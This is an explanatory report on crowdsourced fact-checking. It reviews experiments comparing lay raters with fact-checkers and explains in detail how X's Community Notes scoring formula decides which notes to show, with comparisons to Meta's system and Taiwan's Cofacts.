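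Some of the trouble came from how people searched. About 9% of queries were the article's headline or web address, and 77% of those brought up at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other queries. One false article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". None of the searches that included "famine" without "engineered" before it returned unreliable results, but 63% of those with the full phrase did. Reliable outlets don't use the phrase, so searching for it led back to sites that repeated the story. Researchers use the term "data voids" for topics on which a search engine finds little except poor sources.

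The two studies measured different things, which makes their findings easier to reconcile. Aslett and colleagues counted how many individuals believed a false article, while Resnick and colleagues measured how closely a crowd's average ratings followed a journalist's across hundreds of true and false articles. In Aslett and colleagues' first and fifth experiments, searching also raised belief in true news, by 7.2 and 15 points, more than it raised belief in false news. If true articles gain more than false ones, a crowd can get better at telling them apart even while more of its members believe the false ones. This explains only part of the difference, because in the three experiments where people judged an article before and after searching, belief in false articles rose about 7 points and belief in true ones only 2 to 5.

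The instructions also differed. The crowd raters had to pass a test of whether they understood the task, look for evidence on both sides and submit a link, while Aslett and colleagues' participants had more freedom in how they searched. Aslett and colleagues got similar results when they reworded their instructions, which counts against this explanation, but neither team tried the other's procedure. The age and type of the articles are less promising explanations, because the harm persisted for months and the same selection method supplied much of Resnick and colleagues' material. On those 98 articles from low-quality sites, searching raised a single lay rater's correlation with a journalist from 0.28 to 0.33.

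Telling raters to look up a claim is therefore risky. In the best-supported version, several people search separately for evidence for and against the claim before a platform combines their ratings. Even that could fail if platforms relied on it, because people who spread falsehoods could plant pages for raters to find, as Resnick and colleagues note. This would be easier for search terms that return few results, known as data voids.

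### Who makes a good rater

In the headline study, participants agreed more with fact-checkers if they knew more about politics, preferred the Democratic Party, or were higher in cognitive reflection, the habit of thinking a problem through instead of going with a first impression. Knowledge and reflection predicted agreement among both Democrats and Republicans, which counts against the theory that better reasoners find better arguments for their own side.

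Selecting raters for reflection or party, like selecting them for political knowledge, allowed a smaller crowd but did not significantly improve a crowd of 26, even one made up only of Democrats. The fast experiment showed the same pattern. Political knowledge added only a point or two to the accuracy of simple majority votes, but 10 knowledgeable people did as well as 25 ordinary ones when a machine-learning model combined their answers. Even so, Godel and colleagues, whose crowds had missed their benchmark, concluded that platforms should be cautious about crowds that represent the whole population. Allen and colleagues, whose crowds had apparently reached theirs, saw no need to exclude weaker raters.

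Party made a larger difference in the study with searching. Among people who only skimmed the articles, 3.5 liberals matched one journalist, while 18 conservatives did not. When raters searched, it took 2.1 liberals or 5.5 conservatives. Even groups of 18 conservatives did not match two journalists in any condition. Because these figures measure agreement with journalists, the gap could mean that conservatives judged the articles less accurately or that the journalists shared some of the liberals' political assumptions. Resnick and colleagues say that their data cannot separate the two explanations. In the headline study, Republicans agreed less with fact-checkers even on non-political articles, which suggests that politics does not fully explain the gap, but that study's sample was not nationally representative.

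A platform that balances its raters politically to answer accusations of bias therefore gets somewhat lower agreement with professional fact-checkers, or needs more raters to make up for it.

### Beyond American news articles

*Crowds Can Effectively Identify Misinformation at Scale*, a review by Martel, Allen and colleagues (2024), gives the most favourable overall assessment. It found that crowd ratings correlated strongly with fact-checkers' ratings across studies with different designs, materials and participants. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Crowding Out Falsehoods*, the reviewers consider crowds of about 20 large enough. Three of the four reviewers also worked on the headline study. A strong correlation also doesn't establish that crowds match fact-checkers. In the fast experiment, the crowd's ratings were informative but fell short of the expert benchmark.

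There is broad evidence that people can tell true news from false. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined 67 papers with 194,438 participants in 40 countries. People rated true news as more accurate than false news by a wide margin of 1.12 standard deviations. When they made mistakes, they more often doubted true news than believed false news. Fact-checkers had already rated the false items in these studies as false, so the studies leave out the ambiguous material that platforms have to deal with.

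A platform's cutoff for calling an article true may work on one mixture of articles but produce many wrong labels on another. In the headline study, the best cutoff for the crowd's average rating was slightly above the middle of the scale, which means the raters were a little too generous with those articles. Elsewhere, raters tend to be too sceptical.

Arechar, Allen and colleagues, in *Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents*, had 34,286 people rate headlines about COVID-19. Averaged ratings separated true from false headlines with high accuracy in every country. This is good evidence that averaging works outside the United States, though only on one topic. It does not show that crowds elsewhere would match local fact-checkers on local claims. Political balance may also be harder to achieve in other countries. Allen and colleagues note that the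 two American parties are about equal in size, so neither dominates an average. Where one group is much larger, a simple average could rate its false beliefs about a minority as true.

A harder test, in Argentina, used claims by politicians. Espina Mairal, Bustos and colleagues (2023), in *Interactive Crowdsourcing to Fact-Check Politicians*, asked 180 people, mostly recruited through university mailing lists, to judge 20 statements. The fact-checking organisation Chequeado had rated half of them true and half false, and each half was split equally between left and right. Working alone and without searching, participants judged about 12 correctly, compared with the 10 expected from guessing.

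Some participants then discussed their disagreements with a partner for a minute each. Accuracy improved only when the partner supported the opposing party. A second experiment gave the same result with 240 people who saw supporters' answers instead of talking to a partner. An opponent brings information and objections that a person would not have thought of. The researchers concluded that this improved the pooled judgements as well as the individual ones, even though conversation makes judgements less independent, which should weaken a crowd.

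### AI-generated images

Recent experiments have also asked crowds to decide whether an image is real or AI-made. Individuals are poor at this. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 people judged a difficult mix of real photographs and images generated by Midjourney. They were right 54% of the time and spent about seven seconds on each image.

Averaging ratings helps less with AI-generated visual misinformation than with news. In *SynCred-Bench* (2026), 20 university students judged 100 examples of such misinformation mixed with 100 comparison items, with five students rating each item. Individuals caught 60.2% of the AI-generated examples and wrongly flagged 35.8% of the others. A majority vote of the five caught 63.0% and wrongly flagged 27.0%. If the students' mistakes had been independent, the vote would have caught about 69% and wrongly flagged about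 25%. The vote fell short mainly on detection because the most convincing fakes fooled most of the students, a problem that adding more people of the same kind would not fix.

Communities with practice do better. *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May -- For Now* (2026) covers the Reddit forum r/RealOrAI, where users judge images and videos together and an automated moderator records the right answers. On posts where the submitter knew the answer, the community's combined judgement was right 72.3% of the time. Its accuracy fell over the study period as members grew more inclined to suspect AI. None of these three tests included professional fact-checkers, so they don't show whether experts would have done better. The task also differs from fact-checking, because knowing whether an image is AI-made doesn't settle whether the report it accompanies is true.

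## How does Community Notes decide which notes to show?

To find notes with support from people who usually disagree, X's bridging algorithm uses the ratings alone, without any information about the raters' politics.

The algorithm has to work with raters whom nobody selected, whereas researchers chose the raters in the experiments. Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), who developed the method at Twitter, report in *Birdwatch* that a large majority of ratings came from people who came across a post while using the site normally, so an author's followers were more likely than others to rate notes on that author's posts. A plain average would therefore depend heavily on whose followers rated the note. The task also differs from the one in the experiments, because raters judge whether a proposed correction is helpful, not whether the post is accurate.

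### From proposal to status

In the 2021 pilot, Twitter accepted American users who had a verified phone number, two-factor authentication and no rule violations in the past year. New contributors now start by rating other people's notes. They gain points when their rating matches the status a note eventually gets and lose points when it doesn't. Once they have five points, they can write their own notes.

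A new note has the status "Needs More Ratings", and only contributors can see it. They find it under the post or in a list where X favours recent posts, posts that it expects to collect many likes and reposts, and notes whose writers have a good record. Each rater chooses "helpful", "somewhat helpful" or "not helpful", and can tick reasons such as missing sources. The formula counts these choices as 1, 0.5 and 0.

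A note needs at least five ratings before its status can change to "Currently Rated Helpful", which makes it visible to everyone under the post, or "Currently Rated Not Helpful". Most notes never change status, and only about one in ten is shown publicly.

X holds back a note that has just qualified to be shown so that more ratings can arrive. Under the rules X published in March 2025, the delay lasted at least 30 minutes, and up to 180 minutes if a separate model predicted that the note would soon stop qualifying. The model's inputs include how suddenly the ratings arrived, which side they came from, and how people rated other notes on the same post. It can delay a note but cannot reject one. Laprevotte gives a newer range of 30 to 60 minutes.

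X recalculates the scores about every hour, so a shown note can disappear and come back. A note's status locks two weeks after it is written. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs, 2026) followed 43,782 notes that appeared publicly between late 2022 and mid-2024, and 30.2% of them later lost that status. The number of ratings surged once a note was public. Contributors with views similar to the author's became more supportive, and those with opposing views became more negative. Showing a note therefore changes the ratings that its status depends on. X has refined the holding period since then, so the share that disappears may now be lower.

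### The scoring formula

An early version of Birdwatch recommended a note if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful". To make partisan voting less effective, Wojcik's team tried several families of replacements on the pilot data, which held about 160,000 ratings from 7,544 people, and chose this one:

predicted rating = overall mean + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness score + (rater factor × note factor)

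The **overall mean** is one number for the whole system that reflects how readily raters in general call notes helpful. The **rater's generosity** is how much more or less readily one person does so than average.

The **rater factor** is a person's position on a scale of viewpoints, and the **note factor** is a note's position on the same scale. The model adds the product of the two factors to the predicted rating, which raises the rating when the factors have the same sign and lowers it when their signs differ. For example, a note at −0.8 gets 0.4 added to its predicted rating from a rater at −0.5, and 0.4 subtracted from its predicted rating from a rater at +0.5.

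The **helpfulness score**, also called the note intercept, is the support for a note that the other terms don't explain. It equals the predicted rating from someone in the middle of the scale, minus the overall mean and that person's generosity. X compares this score with its threshold.

Community Notes infers each rater's position on a scale from who agrees with whom, without being given anyone's politics. On X, the scale largely matches the American political divide. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports that negative positions, or "factors", go with left-leaning rating patterns and positive ones with right-leaning patterns. Each person's factor is a single number, and *Two Fault Lines* (2026) quotes X's explanation that this is "to avoid overfitting", meaning fitting the noise in the data. X expects to add dimensions as the data grow.

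The method, called matrix factorization, is common in recommendation systems. A film service uses the product of the two factors to find films that suit a particular viewer, while X estimates the product so that it can remove its effect from a note's score.

### How X fits the numbers

The ratings form a huge table with a row for each rater and a column for each note, and nearly every cell is empty. Laprevotte puts its size at about 1.5 million raters and 3 million notes. Each rater and each note needs two numbers, so the fit has to estimate about 9 million of them. It looks for the values that make this total as small as possible:

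sum of (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (sum of squared intercepts) + 0.03 × (sum of squared factors)

The intercepts are the overall mean, the raters' generosity and the notes' scores. The first part of the total is the ordinary least-squares error. The other two are penalties that pull every number towards zero unless the ratings justify moving it. Without them, a note with two enthusiastic ratings could get a very high score by luck.

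The model penalizes intercepts five times as heavily as factors, so when viewpoint and helpfulness could explain the same ratings about equally well, it attributes most of the support to viewpoint. *Community Notes by X*, an online explainer, traces this choice to the founding paper's preference for precision over recall, meaning that the designers would rather leave out a good note than show a bad one.

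To appear publicly, a note needs a score of at least 0.40 and a note factor between −0.5 and 0.5. Its "helpful" ratings must also outnumber its "not helpful" ratings by a large enough margin. X raises the required score to 0.50 if the note's critics keep giving the same reason for disliking it. A public note stays visible until its score falls 0.01 below the threshold, which stops notes from repeatedly appearing and disappearing.

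The score threshold for "Currently Rated Not Helpful" is −0.05 − 0.8 × the absolute value of the note factor. A note with a factor of zero must score below −0.05, and one with a factor of 0.5 must score below −0.45, so it is hard for a note that one side likes to get this status. In February 2025 X (2025) added a second route for notes that both sides dislike. It requires at least three raters on each side, an average rating of 0.4 or less from each side, and a combined average of 0.3 or less.

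### Two notes with the same share of support

Suppose every rater is either left-leaning, with a factor of −0.5, or right-leaning, with a factor of +0.5. The overall mean and each rater's generosity add up to 0.2. Three notes each receive 100 ratings, all either "helpful" or "not helpful".

| Note | "Helpful" from left | "Helpful" from right | Total "helpful" | Score | Note factor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
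| A | 80 of 80 | 0 of 20 | 80% | 0.29 | −0.94 | Not shown |
| B | 40 of 50 | 40 of 50 | 80% | 0.55 | 0 | Shown |
| C | 50 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 70% | 0.46 | −0.56 | Not shown |

Notes A and B have the same share of "helpful" ratings, so the old 84% rule would have treated them identically. Note A's left-leaning raters all gave it 1, which is 0.8 above their usual 0.2. Its right-leaning raters all gave it 0, which is 0.2 below their usual rating. A rater in the middle should therefore rate it 0.3 above their usual, halfway between +0.8 and −0.2. Note A's 80% depends on the mix of people who rated it, and the formula corrects for that mix. The penalties then lower its score from 0.3 to 0.29.

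Raters on both sides gave Note B 0.8 on average, 0.6 above their baseline. Viewpoint explains none of that difference, so all of it goes into the note's score, which the penalty reduces to 0.55.

Note C's average support is high enough to pass the score threshold because equal numbers from each side rated it. But it still fails, because the gap in support between the sides is wide enough to push its note factor beyond −0.5.

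The two sides do not have to support a note equally. If all 50 left-leaning raters and 30 of the 50 right-leaning raters called a note helpful, it would score 0.55 with a factor of about −0.37, and pass. Bridging requires substantial support from the side that likes the note less, but this can fall well short of consensus. This calculation holds the raters' numbers fixed, while X estimates everyone's at the same time, so each note slightly changes the factors used for all the others.

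### Why a note needs many ratings

The penalty on the score is fixed, while the evidence against it grows with each rating. A note with few ratings therefore gets a lower score than an equally well-liked note with many. Laprevotte worked out the size of this effect. Take each rating of a note and subtract the overall mean, the rater's generosity and the viewpoint term. What remains is that rating's leftover support. For a note with *k* ratings:

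score = average leftover support × *k* / (*k* + 8.97)

The effect is the same as adding about nine ratings with no support to every note. The 8.97 is the penalty of 0.15 multiplied by the average number of ratings per note, about 60. To reach a score of 0.40, a note therefore needs average leftover support of at least 0.40 × (1 + 8.97/*k*). The last column below converts this into a share of "helpful" ratings for the raters in the example above, assuming equal numbers on each side.

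| Ratings | Average leftover support needed | Share of "helpful" needed in the example |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.12 | Impossible |
| 10 | 0.76 | 96% |
| 20 | 0.58 | 78% |
| 50 | 0.47 | 67% |
| 100 | 0.44 | 64% |
| 1,000 | 0.40 | 60% |

So the official minimum of five ratings means little in practice. With only five, a note would need leftover support above 1. Because 1 is the highest rating anyone can give, only unusually strict raters or political opponents could provide that much. With ten ratings, a note still needs nearly unanimous support.

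This rule is cautious given that eight to a dozen ratings per article often came close to a professional's judgment in the experiments. The caution makes sense because contributors on X choose what to rate and may coordinate, whereas raters in the experiments did not choose their articles. A higher bar for notes with few ratings guards against chance results and easy manipulation.

The scoring formula also holds back many notes that people like. Laprevotte rebuilt the main scoring model and found 529,847 notes that met every condition he could reproduce except the score. A third of them (178,783) had average leftover support of at least 0.40 and lacked only enough ratings. Waiting rarely helps, because most notes soon stop receiving ratings that count. Among those at least 180 days old, 44.3% received none after their first day and 68.8% received none after the third. His reconstruction matches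 X's decisions only roughly. It passes 77.8% of the notes that X's main model showed, but that model did not show about a third of the notes the reconstruction passes. The exact counts are therefore uncertain, but the effect of the penalty follows directly from the formula.

### When a supporting rating lowers the score

A favourable rating can lower a note's score if it adds less leftover support than the note's current score. For example, a note with 20 ratings and average leftover support of 0.58 has a score of 0.400. If another rater with a baseline of 0.2 calls it "somewhat helpful", that rating adds leftover support of 0.3. The rating is higher than that person usually gives, but 0.3 is below the note's score, so the score falls to 0.397. A fully "helpful" rating can also lower the score if it comes from someone who calls almost everything helpful.

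The other way involves the viewpoint term. Suppose mildly left-leaning raters have rated a note fairly well, and a strongly left-leaning rater then calls it helpful. The model may now fit the ratings best if support rises towards the left. The note factor then moves further from zero, so viewpoint explains more of both the earlier support and the new rating, leaving less for the score to explain.

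A single rating usually moves a note's score very little, and the 0.01 margin keeps the smallest drops from hiding notes already on display. But near the threshold, a favourable rating can keep a note hidden, which is awkward for a public system because contributors reasonably assume that such a rating helps the note.

### Rater reputation and extra filters

X has added several layers to the original formula. In the main model, X fits the formula twice and removes some raters in between. Under a 2024 version of X's rules, a contributor's ratings count in the second fit only if they have rated at least ten notes with at least five ratings each and have a rater helpfulness score of at least 0.66. This score depends mostly on how often their early ratings matched the status that a note eventually received.

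The filter removes careless and hostile raters, but it also gives contributors a reason to guess the outcome rather than give their own opinion. When raters try to predict each other's ratings, those ratings carry less information than independent ones, as the jury theorem implies.

Contributors who pass have equal influence on a note's score, once the formula has accounted for viewpoint. Goyal, Arora and Goel (2026) argue in *Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* that this wastes information, because some raters are much better judges than others. They propose estimating each rater's quality, so that the formula needs fewer ratings to reach a decision and is harder to manipulate.

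Other filters use the reasons that raters tick. If unexpectedly many raters tick "incorrect" when the model would not predict it, X raises the note's threshold or blocks it entirely, depending on how strong the signal is. A similar score penalises notes that raters across the spectrum describe as harassment or abuse.

### Separate models for regions and topics

X runs several versions of the formula on different parts of the data and then reconciles the results. The Core model handles notes whose ratings come mostly from countries where the programme is well established, such as the United States. The Expansion model handles notes from countries where it is newer. For the Topic models, X assigns posts to a subject using keywords and a trained classifier, then fits the formula to that subject's notes alone. These models skip the reputation filter because the filter would remove too many ratings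 from their smaller datasets.

The direction of the viewpoint scale is arbitrary, since reversing the sign of every factor leaves all the predictions unchanged. If two groups of contributors rarely rate the same notes, the model may place left-leaning people at the negative end in one group and at the positive end in the other. The formula would then count agreement within one camp as agreement across camps. To avoid this, X first fits the model to notes rated mainly by one established group, then uses those results as the starting point for everyone else.

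In late 2025 X added the Gaussian scorer, a second learned model that can show notes with fewer ratings after the Core model has evaluated them. X at first showed the notes selected by the scorer only to a random test group, then put the scorer into full use on 10 November 2025. The table of required ratings above therefore describes only the Core model.

### Publishing by precedent

Laprevotte proposes keeping the viewpoint model but replacing the threshold. Under his rule, X would show a new note if the evidence for it is at least as strong as the evidence for notes X has already shown.

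The rule describes each note with eight numbers, four for each side of the political scale:

- the total weight of support from that side
- the total weight of opposition
- the number of raters
- the number of raters far from the centre, with factors of at least 0.35 in size

Each person's support or opposition is measured relative to how generously they usually rate, and capped so that no one has too much influence. One note beats another if, on each side, it has at least as much support, at least as many raters, at least as many raters far from the centre, and no more opposition.

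X would show a note that beats at least five earlier shown notes, provided that no note with "not helpful" status beats it. The note's total support must also equal roughly eight typical ratings, and the note must still pass if one hypothetical opposing rating of maximum weight is added on either side. Because the rule adds up support instead of averaging it, an extra favourable rating can never disqualify a note.

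He tested the rule on 857,256 notes that contributors wrote between 10 November 2025 and 30 August 2026, using only earlier notes as precedents. He replayed the ratings in the order they arrived and compared the results with X's actual decisions.

| | Notes |
|---|---|
| Shown by X | 91,670 |
| Shown by the precedent rule | 105,019 |
| Shown by both | 69,074 |
| Shown only by the rule | 35,945 |
| Shown only by X | 22,596 |

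Running the rule alongside X's system would have increased the number of shown notes by 39.2%. Among notes that both selected, the rule was first in 68.7% of cases, and its median lead across all of these notes was 0.9 hours. The rule's times include an added 65 minutes for X's processing and holding delays.

To judge quality, he used ratings from contributors to whom X had shown notes at random, since they are less likely to have chosen a note because of its subject. Excluding "somewhat helpful" ratings, 85.8% of ratings on notes that only the rule selected were "helpful", compared with 86.5% on notes that only X selected and 92.0% on notes that both selected. The added notes were therefore rated about as helpful as those only X selected, but below the 90.8% average for all the notes X showed.

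Some of the extra notes are ones that a lower threshold would not admit. When he lowered the threshold in his copy of the Core model until it added a similar number of notes, the notes that only his rule selected did 3.4 points better than those that only the lower threshold selected. But the notes that only a loosened copy of the newer Gaussian scorer selected rated 2.1 points higher than those that only his rule selected, though few of the latter had enough random ratings to grade.

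The replay's main weakness is that it cannot include the ratings people would have given if the notes had appeared earlier. This matters because Chuai and colleagues found that publication itself brings in a wave of opposing ratings. Even in the replay, 34.1% of the added notes no longer met the rule's own conditions when their status locked. If X kept rechecking notes until that point, 22,351 additions would remain, with 91.0% "helpful" ratings, but some readers would have seen notes that later disappeared. The rule would also make it harder for coordinated accounts to suppress a note and easier for them to promote one.

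### What Meta publishes about its scoring

Chuai and colleagues and Laprevotte could reconstruct X's scores from the code and the daily data that X makes public.

Meta built its system on X's public algorithm but does not publish its own version. According to Meta, the system uses only contributors' rating history to work out who normally disagrees. Contributors must be over 18 and have an account more than six months old. They rate notes "helpful" or "not helpful", with no middle option, and cannot change a rating once they have submitted it. Their ratings start to count after they have made ten.

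Meta uses an example about football videos to explain to contributors why rating histories matter. Alex and Harshita rate the same five notes helpful, while Maria rates all five unhelpful. If all three then rate a new note helpful, Maria's rating is stronger evidence of broad appeal than Harshita's. The rater factor expresses this idea as a number.

A published note on Meta can disappear and return for two weeks after publication, whereas X counts the two weeks from when the contributor wrote the note. Meta also lets the author of a post ask for another review, in which different contributors rate the note while it stays visible. If they agree that it is unhelpful, Meta takes it down.

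Meta has not published the formula, the score a note needs, the penalties or the ratings. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Meta uses one viewpoint scale or several, or how many ratings a well-liked note must collect before it appears. Meta says it is working on how to share more information.

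## Are crowd-written notes accurate, and how much do they rely on fact-checkers?

Most notes that X shows on COVID-19 vaccines are accurate, according to the one study in which medical experts graded a random sample. There is much less evidence about notes on political and breaking news. Few notes cite professional fact-checkers, but those that do are more likely to appear publicly. Volunteers cite fact-checkers most often for conspiracy theories and other claims that are hard to refute in a few lines.

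### Medical reviewers and vaccine notes

The study that researchers usually cite on the accuracy of Community Notes appeared in the medical journal JAMA in 2024. A team led by John Ayers of the University of California San Diego found 657 notes about COVID-19 vaccination from December 2022 to December 2023. CIDRAP's *X's crowdsourced tool to counter COVID untruths mainly accurate, credible, researchers say* reports that they drew a random sample of 205. The reviewers, who included an infectious-disease doctor and a virologist, agreed on 96% of the accuracy grades before they resolved their disagreements.

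The Qualcomm Institute's *Study Finds X's (Formerly Twitter's) Community Notes Provide Accurate, Credible Answers* reports that 200 of 205 sampled notes (97.5%) were entirely accurate. Four (2%), which touched on questions scientists still debate, were partially accurate, and one (0.5%) was inaccurate. With one error in a sample of this size, the true error rate could be as high as about 2.7%. About half the notes cited highly credible sources such as peer-reviewed studies, and 7% cited blogs, tabloids or similar sources.

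The wrong note had passed X's scoring rule and appeared publicly, so the rule lets some errors through. Even if only 0.5% of the 91,670 notes that X showed between November 2025 and August 2026 were wrong, that would be about 450 notes.

The rate may differ on other topics, however. More than a third of the vaccine notes answered conspiracy theories, and medical research had already settled most of the questions. Ayers told The Washington Times (2024) that notes may work better on "obvious misinformation" about medicine than on debatable political posts. His team did not study notes about elections.

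### Birdwatch and published fact-checks

*Crowdsourced Fact-Checking at Twitter* (Saeed, Traub and colleagues, 2022) compared volunteers' verdicts with professionals' on a wider range of topics, using data from the first eight months of the Birdwatch pilot. Software suggested up to ten similar fact-checks for each tweet, and paid workers chose the one that matched, if any did. This produced 2,208 matched tweets, of which 1,793 had a professional verdict that could be compared with the note writers' majority view.

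| Professional verdict on the claim | Notes say misleading | Notes say not misleading | Notes tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not credible | 1,476 | 62 | 55 |
| Credible or mostly credible | 170 | 16 | 14 |

The volunteers and the professionals agreed on 1,492 tweets, or 83%. Someone who called every tweet misleading would have agreed with the professionals more often, on 89%. The volunteers called most of the credible tweets misleading too, partly because people seldom write notes on tweets they believe.

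When most note writers called a tweet misleading, professionals had rated the claim not credible in 90% of cases. The real figure may be higher, because in some of the disagreements the note and the matched fact-check addressed different claims. For example, one tweet said that Chicago police had video of a gun in a 13-year-old boy's hand. The note dealt with what the mayor had said about the gun, while the fact-check dealt with whether the boy was holding it when police shot him. Saeed and colleagues attribute other disagreements to biased note writers.

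The study covers all notes, including the many that Twitter never showed. The volunteers' task was also easy, since most of the tweets repeated claims that professionals had already checked. Only 129 of the 2,208 tweets received a note before the first professional check.

### Cofacts in Taiwan

Programmers from g0v, a civic-technology community, built Cofacts, a volunteer service that fact-checks rumours on LINE, Taiwan's dominant messaging app. LINE conversations are private, so volunteers cannot attach a public note to a message. Instead, users forward a suspicious message to the Cofacts chatbot, which searches a database for it and returns any existing replies, as Taiwan Insight's *Three Musketeers against Mis/disinformation* (2023) explains. If the message is new, a volunteer researches it and adds a reply to the database.

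Each reply labels the message as containing misinformation, correct information, or personal opinion, or as impossible to fact-check. For opinions, volunteers can add articles that take a different view. The chatbot shows all the replies at once and asks whether each one helped, according to Taiwan Insight's *The Bot Fighting Disinformation* (2022).

Cofacts has nothing like X's bridging algorithm. Anyone who registers can reply without a skill test, and other users' votes affect only the order of the replies (Chen, 2026, *Exploring digital solidarity economy in false information management*). Cofacts warns that replies may be wrong or incomplete and asks volunteers to review each other's work.

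Zhao and Naaman (2023), in *Unraveling the Potential of Crowds*, compared Cofacts with two professional outlets, MyGoPen and the Taiwan FactCheck Center. They matched messages to professional articles by text similarity and removed messages that professionals had checked first, because volunteers could have copied the answer. That left 321 messages with a clear true or false verdict from both volunteers and professionals.

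The volunteers and the professional fact-checkers reached the same verdict in 317 of 321 cases (98.8%). The volunteers were not clearly wrong in the other four. In one, a volunteer confirmed that a medical technology was on the market, while MyGoPen reported that a particular hospital did not have it. In another, both verdicts on a haze warning were correct when written.

As in the Birdwatch data, nearly all the messages were false, so calling everything false would have scored 96%. But the Cofacts volunteers also recognised all 12 messages that professionals had rated true, something the Birdwatch writers had seldom done. Twelve is a small sample, and the 321 messages are a tiny part of a site that then held more than 55,000 replies.

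Zhao and Naaman's result also depends on very few people. One account had written about 48% of all the replies on Cofacts, and eight others had written another third. Most of the messages in the comparison had a single reply, so there was usually nothing to average. The study shows that a few dedicated volunteers can be as reliable as professionals, which is different from showing that the average of many hasty ratings can be. Note writing on X is less concentrated, but 1% of authors had still written 36% of the helpful notes since 2024, according to *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025).

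### Political and breaking-news notes

Researchers do not seem to have graded a random sample of shown political notes the way Ayers's team graded vaccine notes. In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes*, X's own engineers (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) still cite the vaccine study as evidence that the notes are accurate. They also report that one AI system, X's Community Writer, produced 52% of the notes shown in June 2026, whereas the older studies describe a programme in which people wrote the notes.

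Most of the available evidence on politics concerns accurate notes that never appeared. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, reported in 2024 that 74% of accurate notes on election misinformation had not won enough agreement to appear, according to Stewart and colleagues. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research organisation, examined notes on roughly 27,000 posts in *The trust consensus paradox* and found that about half dealt with soft news such as culture and lifestyle. A high accuracy rate across all shown notes could therefore be largely due to uncontroversial subjects.

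Raters can reject a note that is plainly true. During the Birdwatch pilot, someone wrote a note on a tweet that called Joe Biden "President In Name Only". The note said that he was president and linked to PolitiFact and the Associated Press. Saeed and colleagues found that 12 of the 14 raters had called those sources unreliable. Twitter had not yet adopted the bridging algorithm, but that algorithm would not have helped this note.

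The same strictness also stops wrong notes, which matters most in the first hours of a story, when good sources are scarce. In the 2026 Los Angeles mayoral election, a post with 2.9 million views promoted a rumour that a batch of votes had included none for Spencer Pratt. One proposed note supported the rumour and cited NBC News and Wikipedia. DiResta explains in *Why X's Community Notes is Struggling to Factcheck the LA Mayoral Election* that news sites had briefly displayed those numbers because the Associated Press's results were lagging. A later version of the note was accurate, and none of the wrong versions got enough agreement to appear.

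A wrong note can do harm even if it never appears publicly, and studies of shown notes miss this kind of error. In October 2025, MSNBC posted a video of a large protest in Boston, and a proposed note wrongly said that the current footage was from 2017. X never showed the note to the public, but contributors could see it, and screenshots spread. Senator Ted Cruz repeated the claim in a tweet that he later deleted, according to CJR's *X Is Using AI Fact-Checkers* (2025).

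### Notes that lose their public status

Chuai and colleagues argue that polarized rating is a better explanation than inaccuracy for why 30% of shown notes later disappeared. If those notes were mostly wrong, X was publishing many errors under its rule and correcting them late.

Their first piece of evidence is which notes disappeared. The odds were about 17% higher for notes on health posts and 18% higher for those on political posts, but 31% lower for those on science posts. Notes on posts by verified users and people with many followers were also more likely to disappear.

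The ratings support the same conclusion. Immediately after publication, the number of ratings rose by 90% for notes that later disappeared, compared with 17% for notes that stayed up. Contributors who usually disagreed with the note's author supplied only about 8% of the ratings in the hours around publication, but their ratings became more negative even for notes that cited high-quality sources. When the researchers recalculated the scores without these contributors' later ratings, scores rose most for the notes that had disappeared.

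This makes a good case that opponents' ratings pushed many notes off the site, but it is weaker evidence that those notes were accurate. Removing negative ratings usually raises a note's score, whether or not the criticism was fair. Chuai and colleagues did not check the notes' facts. They base their view that errors were rare on earlier research on shown notes, including the vaccine study. Reviewers would have to grade a sample of the notes that disappeared to settle the question.

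### How often notes cite fact-checkers

Estimates of how often notes cite professional fact-checkers range from about 1% to 5%. *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (Borenstein, Warren and colleagues, 2025) gives the highest estimate. Among 664,000 English notes that called a post misleading, at least 5% linked to a fact-checking source. The share was 7% among notes rated helpful and 1% among notes rated not helpful.

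Stewart and colleagues found a lower figure, 3.2%, in 671,358 notes from September 2024 to June 2025. Their data covered 79 languages, but language does not explain the difference, because the share was also 3.2% among English notes.

The choice of notes probably explains much of it. Borenstein and colleagues left out about 268,000 English notes that called the post not misleading, and another 44,000 that mentioned ads, spam or phishing. If none of the excluded notes had cited a fact-checker, the share for all English notes would have been about 3.4%.

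The two teams also defined fact-checkers differently. Stewart and colleagues counted only the websites of 185 organisations certified by the IFCN. Borenstein and colleagues used their own list and added any link whose address contained a phrase like "fact-check", which picks up the fact-checking sections of newspapers. An earlier study, which classed those sections as news and used a shorter list, put the share at 1.2%, but of links rather than notes. *References to unbiased sources increase the helpfulness of community fact-checks* (Solovev and Pröllochs, 2025) also counted links and found 3.34%.

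Notes that cite fact-checkers do better. In Stewart and colleagues' data, X showed 12.7% of notes that cited an IFCN member and 8.1% of the others. That puts the share of shown notes with such a citation at about 5%. The advantage varied a great deal between languages:

| Language | Notes citing an IFCN member | All notes rated helpful | Citing notes rated helpful |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 3.2% | 7.8% | 13.8% |
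| Spanish | 3.3% | 9.2% | 10.8% |
| Japanese | 1.7% | 11.6% | 25.2% |
| Portuguese | 3.4% | 13.0% | 12.3% |
| French | 5.3% | 11.2% | 13.3% |
| Italian | 11.2% | 8.0% | 6.9% |
| Turkish | 2.1% | 16.5% | 26.0% |

Italian notes cited fact-checkers most often, but doing so didn't improve their ratings. More than three quarters of the Italian notes that cited fact-checkers linked to organisations that publish mainly in another language, which might put raters off. However, 55% of the Japanese notes that cited fact-checkers also linked to such organisations, and those notes were rated very well.

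None of this proves that the link itself persuades raters, since a claim that professionals have already refuted may be easier to write a good note about. Fact-checking links also divide raters. Borenstein and colleagues found that raters were more likely to praise the sources of notes with these links, but also more likely to call those sources missing or unreliable.

### Spreading professional work or replacing it

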